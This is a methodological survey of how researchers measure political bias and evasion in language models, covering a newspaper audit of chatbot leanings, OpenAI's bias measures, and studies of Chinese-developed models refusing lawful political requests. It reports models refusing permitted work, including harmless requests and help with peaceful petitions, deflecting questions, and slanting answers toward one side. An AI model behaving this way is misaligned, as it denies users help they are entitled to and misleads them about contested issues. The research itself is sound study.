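A large F suggests that the factor separating the groups affects the score. Temperature and top-k had no detectable effect on any model. The number of beams had some effect. Kamal and colleagues report this only for Falcon in their text, but their table also shows a significant effect on Llama 3's social score. Wording changed the economic scores of all four original models, but only Gemma's social score. When the analysis included the fine-tuned versions, wording affected both scores in every model, and fine-tuning affected every score except Falcon's economic score.

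Asking each question once may not be enough, even though decoding settings have little effect on the overall score. That score combines 62 answers, so it can stay about the same while individual answers vary, because the changes partly cancel out.

More surprisingly, fine-tuning on neutral data shifted the score significantly in 26 of 32 cases, while fine-tuning on political data did so in 24. The cases cover four models, two scores and four pairs of datasets. Llama 3's economic score moved by 3.2 points after training on mathematics problems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the score measures a political opinion. Kamal and colleagues conclude that the political content of the data made no distinct difference.

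This is true of how often the scores shifted, but in their detailed results, content often affected how far the scores moved and in which direction. Gemma's economic score moved by about 1.5 points after training on news articles and hardly at all after training on film reviews. In Llama 3, political and neutral conversations moved the social score in opposite directions. Kamal and colleagues also state that people would not change their answers under similar treatment, but they did not test any people. Röttger and colleagues note that wording affects human survey answers too, though much less.

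### The Washington Post audit

In mid-2026 the Washington Post tested six chatbots using written answers instead of multiple choice. It asked each one more than two dozen political questions, requested 30-word answers and switched off personalisation, according to *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság. Journalists then judged whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The following table covers four of the models and is compiled from results in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026).

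| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Both sides | Only right-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with a list of 30 questions. If that is right, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 24 times and only right-leaning ones once, which is very unlikely to be luck. Grok's split was 12 left to 10 right. Fair coin flips on those 22 questions would produce a split at least that uneven about 83 per cent of the time, so the audit is weak evidence that Grok leans left overall. A balanced total can also result from opposite leans on different topics. The Decoder points out that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, in line with Elon Musk's public views.

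Critics objected that the Post's instructions had created the lean, since a 30-word limit leaves little room for two sides. The instructions also asked for simple language. One critic repeated the test with the original instructions and got similar results for GPT-5.5. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62 per cent without the word limit and to 34 per cent without any of the instructions. It fell further, to about 16 per cent, when the critic then kept only questions on which at least 30 per cent of each party's supporters take that party's side. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same steps reduced the share from 38 per cent to zero.

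There was a case for the last step, which changed the questions rather than the format. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, which counted toward its 93 per cent. Few Republicans hold that view, so arguing only against conquest is weak evidence of a model's attitude to the parties. The Decoder makes the related point that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus.

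The objection therefore accounts for most of what the Post measured, which was whether an answer left out one side, but it does not remove the lean. The critic also had two newer language models grade the answers for any preference between the sides. On the questions that do divide the parties, about 73 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers still showed at least a slight preference for the left, compared with about 30 per cent of Claude's. Many answers evidently presented both cases and then favoured one. The grading models may have leans of their own, but the critic had no obvious reason to exaggerate the result.

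The word limit also can't explain the differences between models, because Gemini had the same limit and nearly always presented both sides. The limit may explain why GPT-5.5 gave only one side, but it doesn't explain why that side was nearly always the left, since a word limit favors neither side. That must come from the choice of questions or a real political lean.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study that found a similar pattern in human judgements. Hall, Westwood and Grimmer showed answers from 24 models to more than 10,000 Americans. On 18 of 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. They perceived OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least, which matches the audit a year later. This match is weaker evidence than two independent methods would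 give, because the Post based its method on earlier work by Stanford and Dartmouth researchers, probably this study. The other companies' rankings changed. DeepSeek's models seemed neutral to the raters in 2025, but in the audit 70 per cent of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers contained only left-leaning arguments.

### Different things called bias and evasion

Two tests may also disagree because they measure different behaviours under the same name. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), for example, separates political bias into five measures.

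| Measure | What counts | How common in OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view as illegitimate, beyond disagreeing about facts | Rare |
| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the user's slant | Among the three main forms |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | Among the three main forms |
| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasising one view where several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for only one | Among the three main forms |
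| Political refusal | Declining a political question without a valid reason | Rare |

A forced-choice quiz requires personal political expression, so it can't show whether a model volunteers opinions. The Post's audit measured something close to asymmetric coverage. A model could do badly on the quiz and well on the audit, or the reverse, and the two results might have different causes. User escalation, another kind of bias, is a form of sycophancy, so its direction depends on the user.

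OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles, and used its GPT-5 thinking model to score the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Most of the bias appeared in answers to emotionally charged questions, and charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. Sycophancy alone would not produce that difference, unless the liberal questions were more provocative.

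OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show any political bias. That is a percentage of all responses, including those that have nothing to do with politics, so it is a poor measure of how often political answers are biased. OpenAI wrote the standard for bias and used its own model to grade the responses.

Evasion needs the same treatment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classify a response in three steps. They first check whether it does all, part or none of what the user requested, regardless of what the model claims to be doing. When it does none, they record the reason it gives, if any, such as inability, company policy or ethics. Finally, they record whether the refusal is explicit or implied, and what comes with it, such as an apology, an offer to change the subject or other help the user didn't ask for.

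Li and colleagues applied this scheme to 3,200 responses, collected by giving 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. In 77 per cent of cases, the model's message did nothing the user had asked for. One in ten of these messages never refused explicitly, so counting phrases such as "I can't" would have missed many of them. Fifty-five per cent offered another topic or task, and 39 per cent gave the user some substitute. A safety filter blocked a further 2 per cent of requests, which the researchers rightly counted separately from the model's own refusals.

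The requests were harmful rather than political, so these rates probably don't carry over to contested questions. The stated reasons also differ. Only 1 per cent of the refusals in Li and colleagues' study cited inability, whereas in 95 of the 100 answers that Röttger and colleagues read, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion. The two studies used models from different years, but the contrast is still a reason to test further before attributing both kinds of evasion to one general caution.

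The format of a test can also hide evasion. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) found that two small models almost never refused questions about hazardous knowledge when told to answer with a letter, even questions they usually refused in open form.

### A checklist

Before looking for the cause of a biased or evasive answer, an investigator should do the following:

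- Paraphrase the question in about ten ways that keep its meaning, and set aside any answer that changes with the wording.
- Reverse the question, and calculate the lean from both versions so that a habit of agreeing or disagreeing cancels out.
- Swap the order of the options and of the questions. Röttger and colleagues report that 100 random orderings of the Political Compass statements, in a study by Motoki and colleagues, produced substantially different scores.
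- Allow open answers of ordinary length, without telling the model to take a side.
- Repeat each version many times. If a model refuses about half the time, 20 tries leave a margin of error of roughly 22 percentage points either way, and 100 tries leave about 10.
- Count deflections as well as refusals, judging each answer by whether it does what the user asked. A search for apologies will miss a reply that changes the subject, as some chatbots' Chinese-language answers do.

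## Changing one feature of the request at a time

Once an answer has survived rewording and repetition, an investigator can look for its causes with counterfactual tests. Each test measures how much one feature, such as the referent, changes the refusal rate:

effect of the feature = P(refusal | feature present) − P(refusal | feature absent).

When only one feature of the request changes, any difference in the answers beyond the random variation between runs must come from that feature or from something that changed along with it.

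Researchers have used several versions of this test to find out whether Chinese-developed models refuse political requests out of general caution or because of a restriction specific to China. If the cause is general caution, the models should refuse about as often whichever country a request concerns. If it is a restriction, they should refuse mainly when the request concerns China.

### Crossing two features

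Swapping a single feature measures its effect in only one setting. A factorial design tests every combination of several features, so it also shows whether the effect of one depends on another. For example, an investigator could ask a model for help with either mobilising people or expressing an opinion, and test each request for both the developer's own country and a foreign one.

| | Refusal of mobilising requests | Refusal of opinion requests | Difference |
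|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Foreign | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

The effect of mobilisation is 10 points larger for domestic requests. This difference between the two effects, called the interaction, seems to show that the model is especially sensitive to mobilisation at home.

Many statistical models use log-odds instead of percentages, because a percentage cannot go below 0 or above 100. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). Mobilisation raises the log-odds of refusal by 1.25 for domestic requests and 1.35 for foreign ones, so the interaction is about −0.10. On this scale, the same four numbers make the model seem slightly less sensitive to mobilisation in domestic requests.

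A third option is to compare the result with what would happen if two independent causes could each stop the answer, so that the chances of answering multiply. The model answers 90 per cent of foreign opinion requests, 70 per cent of foreign mobilising requests and 60 per cent of domestic opinion requests. With independent causes, it would answer 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.9, or about 47 per cent, of domestic mobilising requests and refuse 53 per cent, well below the 70 per cent refusal rate in the table. This comparison is the most useful for an investigator who suspects two separate mechanisms.

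A claim that two causes "interact" therefore means little without a stated scale. But an effect that reverses direction or disappears in one row of the table counts as an interaction on all of these scales.

The number of combinations grows quickly as features are added. Researchers can test a random sample of the combinations, or automate the counterfactual investigation, as a method called CHIVE does.

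### Comparing models by origin

The simplest approach to the question about Chinese-developed models is to compare them with models from elsewhere. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese-developed models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects of Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They generally asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

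When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese-developed model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

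Pan and Xu tested some other explanations. If the cause were Chinese-language training text, each model should refuse much less in English. The models did refuse less in English, but the drop was much smaller than the gap between the Chinese-developed and American groups. If the Chinese-developed models were less capable, or built for users with different preferences, the gap should also appear on harmless subjects. It was much narrower on 30 of the questions they had classed as less sensitive.

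These comparisons still can't isolate a cause, because a developer's country affects training text, raters, company policy, legal obligations and filters all at once. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four models, was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. That fits a legal explanation, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, which may explain why it refused less.

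A more important limitation here is that all 145 questions concerned China, so a model that was cautious about dissidents and protests in any country would also have refused the sensitive questions more often than the less sensitive ones. To separate general caution from a restriction specific to China, researchers need to ask about other countries too. Not all the refusals look like deliberate policy, either. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. This could easily be a reaction to an association between words.

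### Removing the political demand

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) changed the prompts instead of comparing developers. They assembled 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed or withheld in five countries. For the other half, a language model took prompts on subjects sensitive in China and adapted them to other countries. One prompt is a request for evidence that Turkey's president lied to Western Muslims.

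GPT-4o then reduced each prompt to its topics, and the researchers inserted these into a fixed question: "Can you answer questions about …?" If Rr is the rate at which a model completely refuses the original prompts and Rc is the rate for the bare topics, their measure is

S = 1 − Rc/Rr.

A model that refuses 40 per cent of the original prompts and 10 per cent of the bare topics has an S of 0.75, so three-quarters of its refusals disappear when only the topic is given. Yadav and colleagues treat the remaining refusals as censorship, reasoning that a bare topic contains no harmful request.

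| Model | Refusal of original prompts (Rr) | Refusal of bare topics (Rc) | S | Partial refusal of bare topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% | 0.90 | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% | 0.58 | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 0.88 | 16.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% | 0.66 | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 0.97 | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 25.8% | 11.8% | 0.54 | 6.5% |
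| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 0.81 | 9.6% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 8B actively apply censorship policies. This conclusion depends on the doubtful assumption that refusing a bare topic is censorship. The fixed question removes the original request's demand but keeps its political topic. A model that avoids Tibetan independence because it avoids all territorial disputes would therefore count as a censor. So would a model that lacks knowledge of the topic, since the researchers class "I don't know" as a complete refusal.

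A fall in refusals can also support opposite conclusions. In their introduction, Yadav and colleagues treat a fall after the politics is removed from a request as a sign of censorship, because it suggests that politics triggered the original refusals. In their formula, however, the refusals that remain are the sign of censorship.

The scores also have problems. On the bare topics, 87 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs were failures, such as irrelevant text or a repetition of the question. The formula for Rc excludes failures, so the rate of 26.7 per cent comes from the remaining 13 per cent of outputs. Complete refusals made up only 3.5 per cent of all outputs, and using that rate would give an S of about 0.95 instead of 0.58. S also depends on how often a model refuses the original prompts. Mixtral and GPT-4o refused bare topics equally often, but GPT-4o has the better score because it refused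 more of the original prompts.

The DeepSeek result is weaker evidence about Chinese-developed models than it seems. The model tested was a version of Meta's Llama 70B that DeepSeek had trained further, not the full R1. It completely refused bare topics far more often than Llama 3.3 70B, but when partial refusals are included, Llama 3.3 refused slightly more often (20.8 per cent against 18.3). Qwen 2.5, the other Chinese-developed model, completely refused bare topics less often than GPT-4o.

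In a second test, the researchers edited the activations of two small models to erase the information that marks a prompt as political. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on the original prompts fell from 63 to 15 per cent, so their political content probably contributed to the refusals. But the same procedure left Llama Guard 3, a safety filter, unable to function, so damage to Llama 3.1 8B may explain part of the fall.

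### Swapping the country and the purpose

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison that the earlier studies lacked. It tested four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), four Chinese-developed ones (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and two small open models.

The first comparison, by origin, used 58 harmful political requests and 58 harmful non-political requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between the Chinese-developed and American models was 18.4 points wider on the political requests. But when the researchers reassigned the eight models to two groups of four in every possible way, 24 per cent of the assignments gave a difference at least as large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini changed the estimate to −0.9. The Chinese-developed models also refused every non-political request, so their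 refusal rate on those requests could not have been any higher. These results don't show whether the extra refusals are specific to politics.

Their main experiment used a factorial design. Each request came from an "ordinary citizen" and concerned lawful, peaceful activity. The researchers varied three features:

- The referent was China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place.
- The purpose was to mobilise people, for example through a strike or petition, or to research and write an opinion piece alone. Liu and colleagues call this difference collective-action potential.
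- The political valence was support for a government policy or opposition to it.

Combining these features with 18 policies gave 216 political requests per model (2 × 2 × 3 × 18). Changing the referent changed only the names of the cities and the government. Two AI reviewers judged whether each answer was a refusal. Human coders checked 480 of the answers and found a similar gap between China and foreign countries.

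The Chinese-developed models refused 86.1 per cent of the English requests about China, 24.0 per cent of those about foreign democracies and 28.5 per cent of those about fictional places. Kimi, for example, helped to organise a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. Liu and colleagues estimated the separate effects with a linear regression,

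refusal = a₁(China) + a₂(fictional) + a₃(mobilising) + a₄(opposing) + model effect + topic effect + error,

in which each term in brackets is 1 if the request has that feature and 0 if not. Foreign, opinion and support are the baseline.

| Change in the request | Effect on Chinese-developed models (standard error) |
|---|---|
| China instead of a foreign democracy | +62.2 points (3.1) |
| Fictional place instead of a foreign democracy | +4.5 points (2.0) |
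| Mobilising instead of giving an opinion | +27.1 points (3.0) |
| Opposition instead of support | +15.0 points (2.4) |

The effects ranked in the same order in a logistic regression, which measures them in log-odds. General caution alone can't explain the first row, because the requested activity was the same in every country.

The refusals don't look like simple loyalty to the government either. The refusal rate rose from 23.6 per cent for opinions to 53.7 per cent for mobilisation among requests that supported a policy, and from 41.7 to 65.7 per cent among requests that opposed one. Suppressing opposition alone would not explain the refusals to help supporters organise. The result resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism of the government but removed posts that could lead to collective action.

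The resemblance is limited because, judging by the published rates, the models also refused many requests that posed neither threat. The four models received 288 requests about China and answered only 40. Of the 288, 72 asked for help with an individual opinion piece supporting the government's policy. Even if all 40 answers were to these requests, the models refused the other 32, or 44 per cent. Neither fear of criticism nor fear of mobilisation can explain those refusals. A broad habit of avoiding Chinese domestic politics explains them better.

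Liu and colleagues also expected mobilisation to matter most when the request concerned China. By the same arithmetic, it raised refusal by at most 27.8 points for China and by at least 26.8 points on average elsewhere, so any extra effect for China was at most about one point. The models already refused at least 72 per cent of opinion requests about China, which left little room for an increase. The effect could still have been larger for China in log-odds.

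The averages conceal large differences between developers.

| Model | Refusal, China | Refusal, foreign democracy | Effect of mobilising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 points |

Doubao also refused most requests about foreign democracies, so it seems to combine a restriction on China with a more general caution. DeepSeek's answers depended strongly on the country, but it refused requests about mobilisation no more often than requests about opinion. The finding about collective action therefore doesn't hold for every Chinese-developed model.

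It is also less certain that mobilisation has to be political to trigger refusals. As a control, each model received twelve non-political requests about activities such as tree planting and blood donation. Refusals rose by 8 percentage points, or two requests in 24, when the request involved organising these activities. The increase was about 19 points larger for political requests. One statistical test gives p = 0.037 for this difference, but another, which accounts for the sample having only four models, gives p = 0.26.

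Lack of understanding is an unlikely explanation. In a separate test in Chinese, the researchers asked the same four models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled individual criticism of the government as non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time. Doubao refused to classify most of the requests about political mobilisation in China but classified all the non-political ones.

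The American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. They refused 22.9 per cent of requests about China and none about foreign democracies. Nearly all of these refusals concerned mobilisation, and the published rates imply that the models refused about 45 per cent of requests for help mobilising people in China. Sensitivity to China is therefore not unique to Chinese-developed models. The American models may have been cautious about helping users do something that could get them arrested, which would also explain why they refused mobilisation against the government more often than mobilisation for it. The same concern could explain some refusals by Chinese-developed models, but hardly their refusals to help write in support of the government.

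### What changes in Chinese

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese-developed models. The effect of mobilising was 29 points, about the same as in English. But the gap between China and foreign democracies shrank from 62 points to about 18, even though one would expect a restriction meant for the Chinese public to be strongest in Chinese.

This is partly because the form of the answers changed. Liu and colleagues report that 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese were deflections, compared with 2 per cent in English. When they counted deflections as failures to help, the gap in Chinese widened to about 32 points, which is still only half the gap in English.

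The word "deflection" is misleading here, because an answer already counts as a refusal under the coding rules if it only sends the user to official channels or answers a safer question. The 23 per cent are answers that gave some of the requested help, often with heavy qualification. A count of refusals alone misses this large change in behaviour between languages. But some of these answers may be evasive and others may be useful but cautious, so the figure doesn't show that Chinese-language answers avoid the question ten times as often.

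The experiment can't show where the restriction came from. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's filter as refusals, so some of the refusals may not have come from the model. The restriction could also have come from the training text or from post-training.

### What else a country's name changes

Replacing only the name of a country still changes the information a model has about the request. Its training data may include thousands of accounts of strikes in France and far fewer of strikes in Wuhan. The data may also include information about the different laws and risks organisers face in the two places. Describing both strikes as lawful in the prompt does not remove this information.

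The 18 policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment included voter-ID requirements, a redistricting plan and campaign-finance rules, all familiar subjects in American politics. A request about "the Chinese government's voter-ID requirements" that mentions Harbin and Shenyang may refer to a policy that doesn't exist. A model could answer evasively because the request makes little sense.

The foreign countries in the experiment were democracies, so a model that was cautious about political activity in any authoritarian state would produce the same gap as one with a restriction specific to China. The fictional places don't solve this problem, because names such as Springfield and Georgetown sound American and the prompts didn't describe the government as authoritarian. This may help explain why models treated fictional and foreign places almost alike.

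An investigator can reduce these problems by adding countries such as Vietnam, Iran and Egypt. If a model refuses requests about China but answers the same requests about these countries, general caution about authoritarian states can't be the main cause. She can also choose policies that exist in every country, ask neutral factual questions first to check what the model knows, and supply a short background to fill any gaps. A fictional country with China's laws and political system would also be a useful comparison, since it would differ from China only in name.

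### Dividing refusals among overlapping causes

When two causes of refusal overlap, the share due to each depends on whether one measures the effect of adding it or removing it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model refuses 5 per cent of requests when neither cause is present, 60 per cent under cause A alone, 70 per cent under cause B alone and 80 per cent under both. Adding A when neither cause is present raises the refusal rate by 55 points. Removing A when both are present lowers it by only 10 points, because B alone still makes the model refuse most requests.

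Both figures are correct. The 10-point figure is useful to a developer who wants to know what removing A would achieve, and the 55-point figure to a critic who wants to know whether A alone could have produced the refusals. Neither shows how much of the total 75-point increase is due to each cause.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, gives one way of doing so. It averages what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could arrive. With two causes there are two orders:

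A's share = ½ × [(60 − 5) + (80 − 70)] = 32.5 points

B's share = ½ × [(70 − 5) + (80 − 60)] = 42.5 points

The shares add up to 75. They divide the total fairly, but they don't predict what would happen if a developer removed either cause. Removing A would save fewer than 32.5 points.

On average, the Chinese-developed models refused 23.6 per cent of requests for supportive opinions and 65.7 per cent of requests for mobilisation against a policy, an increase of 42.1 points. The same calculation gives Shapley shares of about 27 points for mobilising and 15 for opposition. These match the regression estimates, because the two methods always agree in a balanced design with two features.

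The two features also combine about as independent causes would. Opposition and mobilisation together raise refusal by 6 points less than the sum of their separate effects. But if each feature independently reduced the chance of an answer, the models would refuse 64.7 per cent of the requests that combine them, and they refused 65.7 per cent. The averages therefore give little reason to think the two features work through a single mechanism, though each average covers four quite different models.

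### How one study apportioned false refusals

With more than two or three features, testing every combination takes a lot of runs. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they studied false refusals (refusals of harmless requests) in *No for Some, Yes for Others*. Earlier research had found that models refuse more often when a prompt mentions a persona, such as "a Muslim person" or "a transgender woman". The researchers wanted to know how much of this was due to the persona and how much to other choices in the experiments.

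The researchers combined 15 personas with 16 open models, three tasks and nine wordings. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is and how offensive it is. For each text, the researchers randomly chose ten of the 135 combinations of persona and wording.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues then measured how much knowing one factor changes the expected refusal rate. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the average gap between the refusal rate at each setting of the factor and the overall rate. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. They suggest that earlier studies overestimated the effect of personas.

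The ranking depends on which models are included. Two old ones, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, produced about 72 per cent of the refusals if each task counts equally. With that weighting, the published rates give an average gap of about 9 points for the choice of model and 5 for the task. Without the two Llama 2 models, the gaps are about 2.6 and 1.9 points, so model choice loses almost all of its lead.

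The ranking of persona above wording is also less certain than it seems. In a logistic regression on the same data, the largest persona effect was 2.62, for "a Black person" relative to the baseline, "an atheist". But seven of the eight wording effects were larger in magnitude than the third-largest persona effect, 1.37 for "a transgender woman". Counting refusals by their opening words may have distorted both the persona and wording effects. Some prompts asked whether a member of a group would classify a text a certain way, and the researchers counted any answer beginning with "No," as a refusal. A model might also reasonably decline to guess how Black people in general would judge a text.

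Some models rarely refused unless two factors occurred together. On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5 32B refused about 52 per cent of persona prompts that left the form of the answer open. It refused almost none when the prompt demanded a label, and none when the prompt mentioned no persona. Removing either the persona or the open format would have prevented nearly all the refusals, but the Shapley method would give each factor half of the 52 percentage points.

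## Tracing a pattern to a stage of training, and to the developer's intent

Liu and colleagues swapped the country in a request and found that a model treated China differently, but such a test can't show how the difference arose. It may come from the pre-training text, from the examples and ratings used in post-training, or from a filter or instruction that the developer added afterwards. The source matters for inferring a motive, because somebody wrote the instructions in a system prompt, but a slant that comes from millions of web pages may not reflect anyone's decision.

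To find out where in training a bias began, an investigator can give the same test to a base model and to its post-trained version. If both show the bias, it probably began in pre-training. If only the post-trained version shows it, post-training either created the bias or brought out one that the test could not detect in the base model.

### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, made this comparison for seven pairs of small open models, three from Western companies (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 4 8B) and four from Chinese ones (Qwen 2.5 7B, Baichuan 2 7B, Yi 1.5 9B and GLM 4 9B). They gave each model short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one country shooting down the other's military aircraft for entering its airspace. They used all 28 pairings of eight countries and wrote the accounts in English,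 French and Chinese.

The model then had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. Its score for a country is the log-odds of choosing it,

log P(this country) − log P(the other country),

averaged over both orders of the two names, so that a habit of picking the first option cancels out. A score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in the country's favour.

Each model was also asked the opposite question, which country had acted less justifiably. A model with a real preference should reverse its answer. Bladon and Bent kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answer reversed in at least 70 per cent of the combinations of model and language. A threshold of 50 per cent would have kept 75 scenarios, and the effects would have been in the same direction.

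The table gives the scores for China in English.

| Chinese-developed model | Base | Post-trained | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's base model was close to neutral, and its post-trained version strongly favoured China. The paper's abstract reports an 18-fold shift in odds, but that figure is the post-trained model's odds (e^2.91). The base model's odds were slightly below even, so the shift was about 21-fold (e^3.06).

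The three Western models moved away from China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Bladon and Bent conclude that six of the seven families moved toward the maker's side. If each direction were a coin flip, a split of six to one or more extreme would occur with probability

2 × (7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 0.125.

A t-test, which also accounts for the size of the shifts, gives p = 0.032. "The maker's side" here refers only to China. The French model, Mistral, scored −1.46 for France when the prompt was in English. It favoured France only when the prompt was in French (+0.45), and the American model Gemma favoured France slightly more in that language (+0.57).

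GLM and Yi complicate the count. GLM's post-trained version almost always begins its answer with a line break, so at first its probabilities for the two options were close to zero. The researchers then supplied the line break themselves and measured again. GLM's base model also had much stronger preferences between countries than the other base models, and post-training weakened those preferences. Bladon and Bent suspect that this base model had already seen instruction data. They exclude it from their claim that base models are nearly neutral, but they still include GLM in the six out of seven. Without GLM, the count is five out of six (p = 0.22), and repeating the t-test on the published shifts gives a p of about 0.07.

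Yi is the exception to the pattern. It often opens its answer with a bracket, and when the researchers corrected for this, the results showed a move away from China. The uncorrected results had suggested a move toward it.

Post-training could have produced some of the other shifts simply by making models more decisive. The six base models apart from GLM all scored slightly below zero on China, so greater decisiveness would have pushed their scores further down. The scores of Yi and the three Western models did fall, but greater decisiveness can't explain how Qwen, Baichuan and GLM moved. Baichuan's final score is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and GLM's starting score is doubtful, so the evidence that post-training created a preference comes mainly from Qwen.

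The evidence about Qwen is good but not uniform. Its preference for China kept the same direction under three other wordings of the question, and an instruction to answer as neutrally as possible reduced it by about half. The preference extended to invented countries, of which Qwen rated "Zhaodong" highest and "Bretherland" lowest. But when the model could write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, it chose China in only about 52 per cent of 60 answers. The probabilities behind those choices still leaned toward China, though much less than before (+0.84), and a user who read only the answers would hardly have noticed.

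### What a neutral base model can hide

A base model may score near zero because it has no preference, or because it has one that the test doesn't bring out. Qwen's base model put 99.8 per cent of its probability on the two permitted answers, which shows that it followed the format but not that it used the details of the dispute. A model that chose purely by position would also score zero once the researchers averaged the two orders. Bladon and Bent accept that their base models may have hidden leanings.

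*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds believable. On three of them, the base versions of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, scored between −0.09 and 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. After fine-tuning on instruction data (example requests with good answers), the scores reached 0.53. Anyone who compared only these scores would have blamed the instruction data.

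Itzhak and colleagues went further and crossed the two stages. They fine-tuned each base model on its own instruction data and on the other model's, three times for each combination, which made twelve new models. If the biases came from the instruction data, models that shared the data should resemble each other. If they came from pre-training, models that shared a base should. The researchers measured this with several statistics, including the silhouette score,

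s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is a model's average distance from others in its own group and b is its average distance from the other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are clearly separate, and a score near 0 that they overlap. Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, and grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028. Both numbers are low, but pre-training clearly mattered more. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

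The effect attributed to "pre-training" here includes any effect of model size and design, because OLMo and T5 also differ in both. The experiment still shows that a bias can first appear in post-training but depend mainly on the base model.

Ratings give pre-training another way to shape the result. In the standard theory, training a model against a reward model r changes the probability of an answer y to a prompt x as follows:

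P_after(y | x) = P_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here β sets how strongly training follows the reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers A and B, this becomes

log-odds after = log-odds before + β × [r(A) − r(B)].

Pre-training may have contributed to the shift even though all of it comes from the reward model, because developers usually build a reward model from a pre-trained language model, which already has biases.

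Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether those leanings survive. They had ten leading reward models, each based on Llama or Gemma, score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma-based ones favored words about love and relationships. The underlying language models differed in the same way before they became reward models.

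The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical human preferences. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training but never closed. Roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of it but did not close the gap between either model and Qwen. Love and freedom are only distantly related to partisan politics, and one-word answers are an unusual test. Still, a company that trains its assistant with a reward model built on another developer's base model could give the assistant a leaning found in neither its own raters nor its own pre-training text.

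### Following one model through every stage

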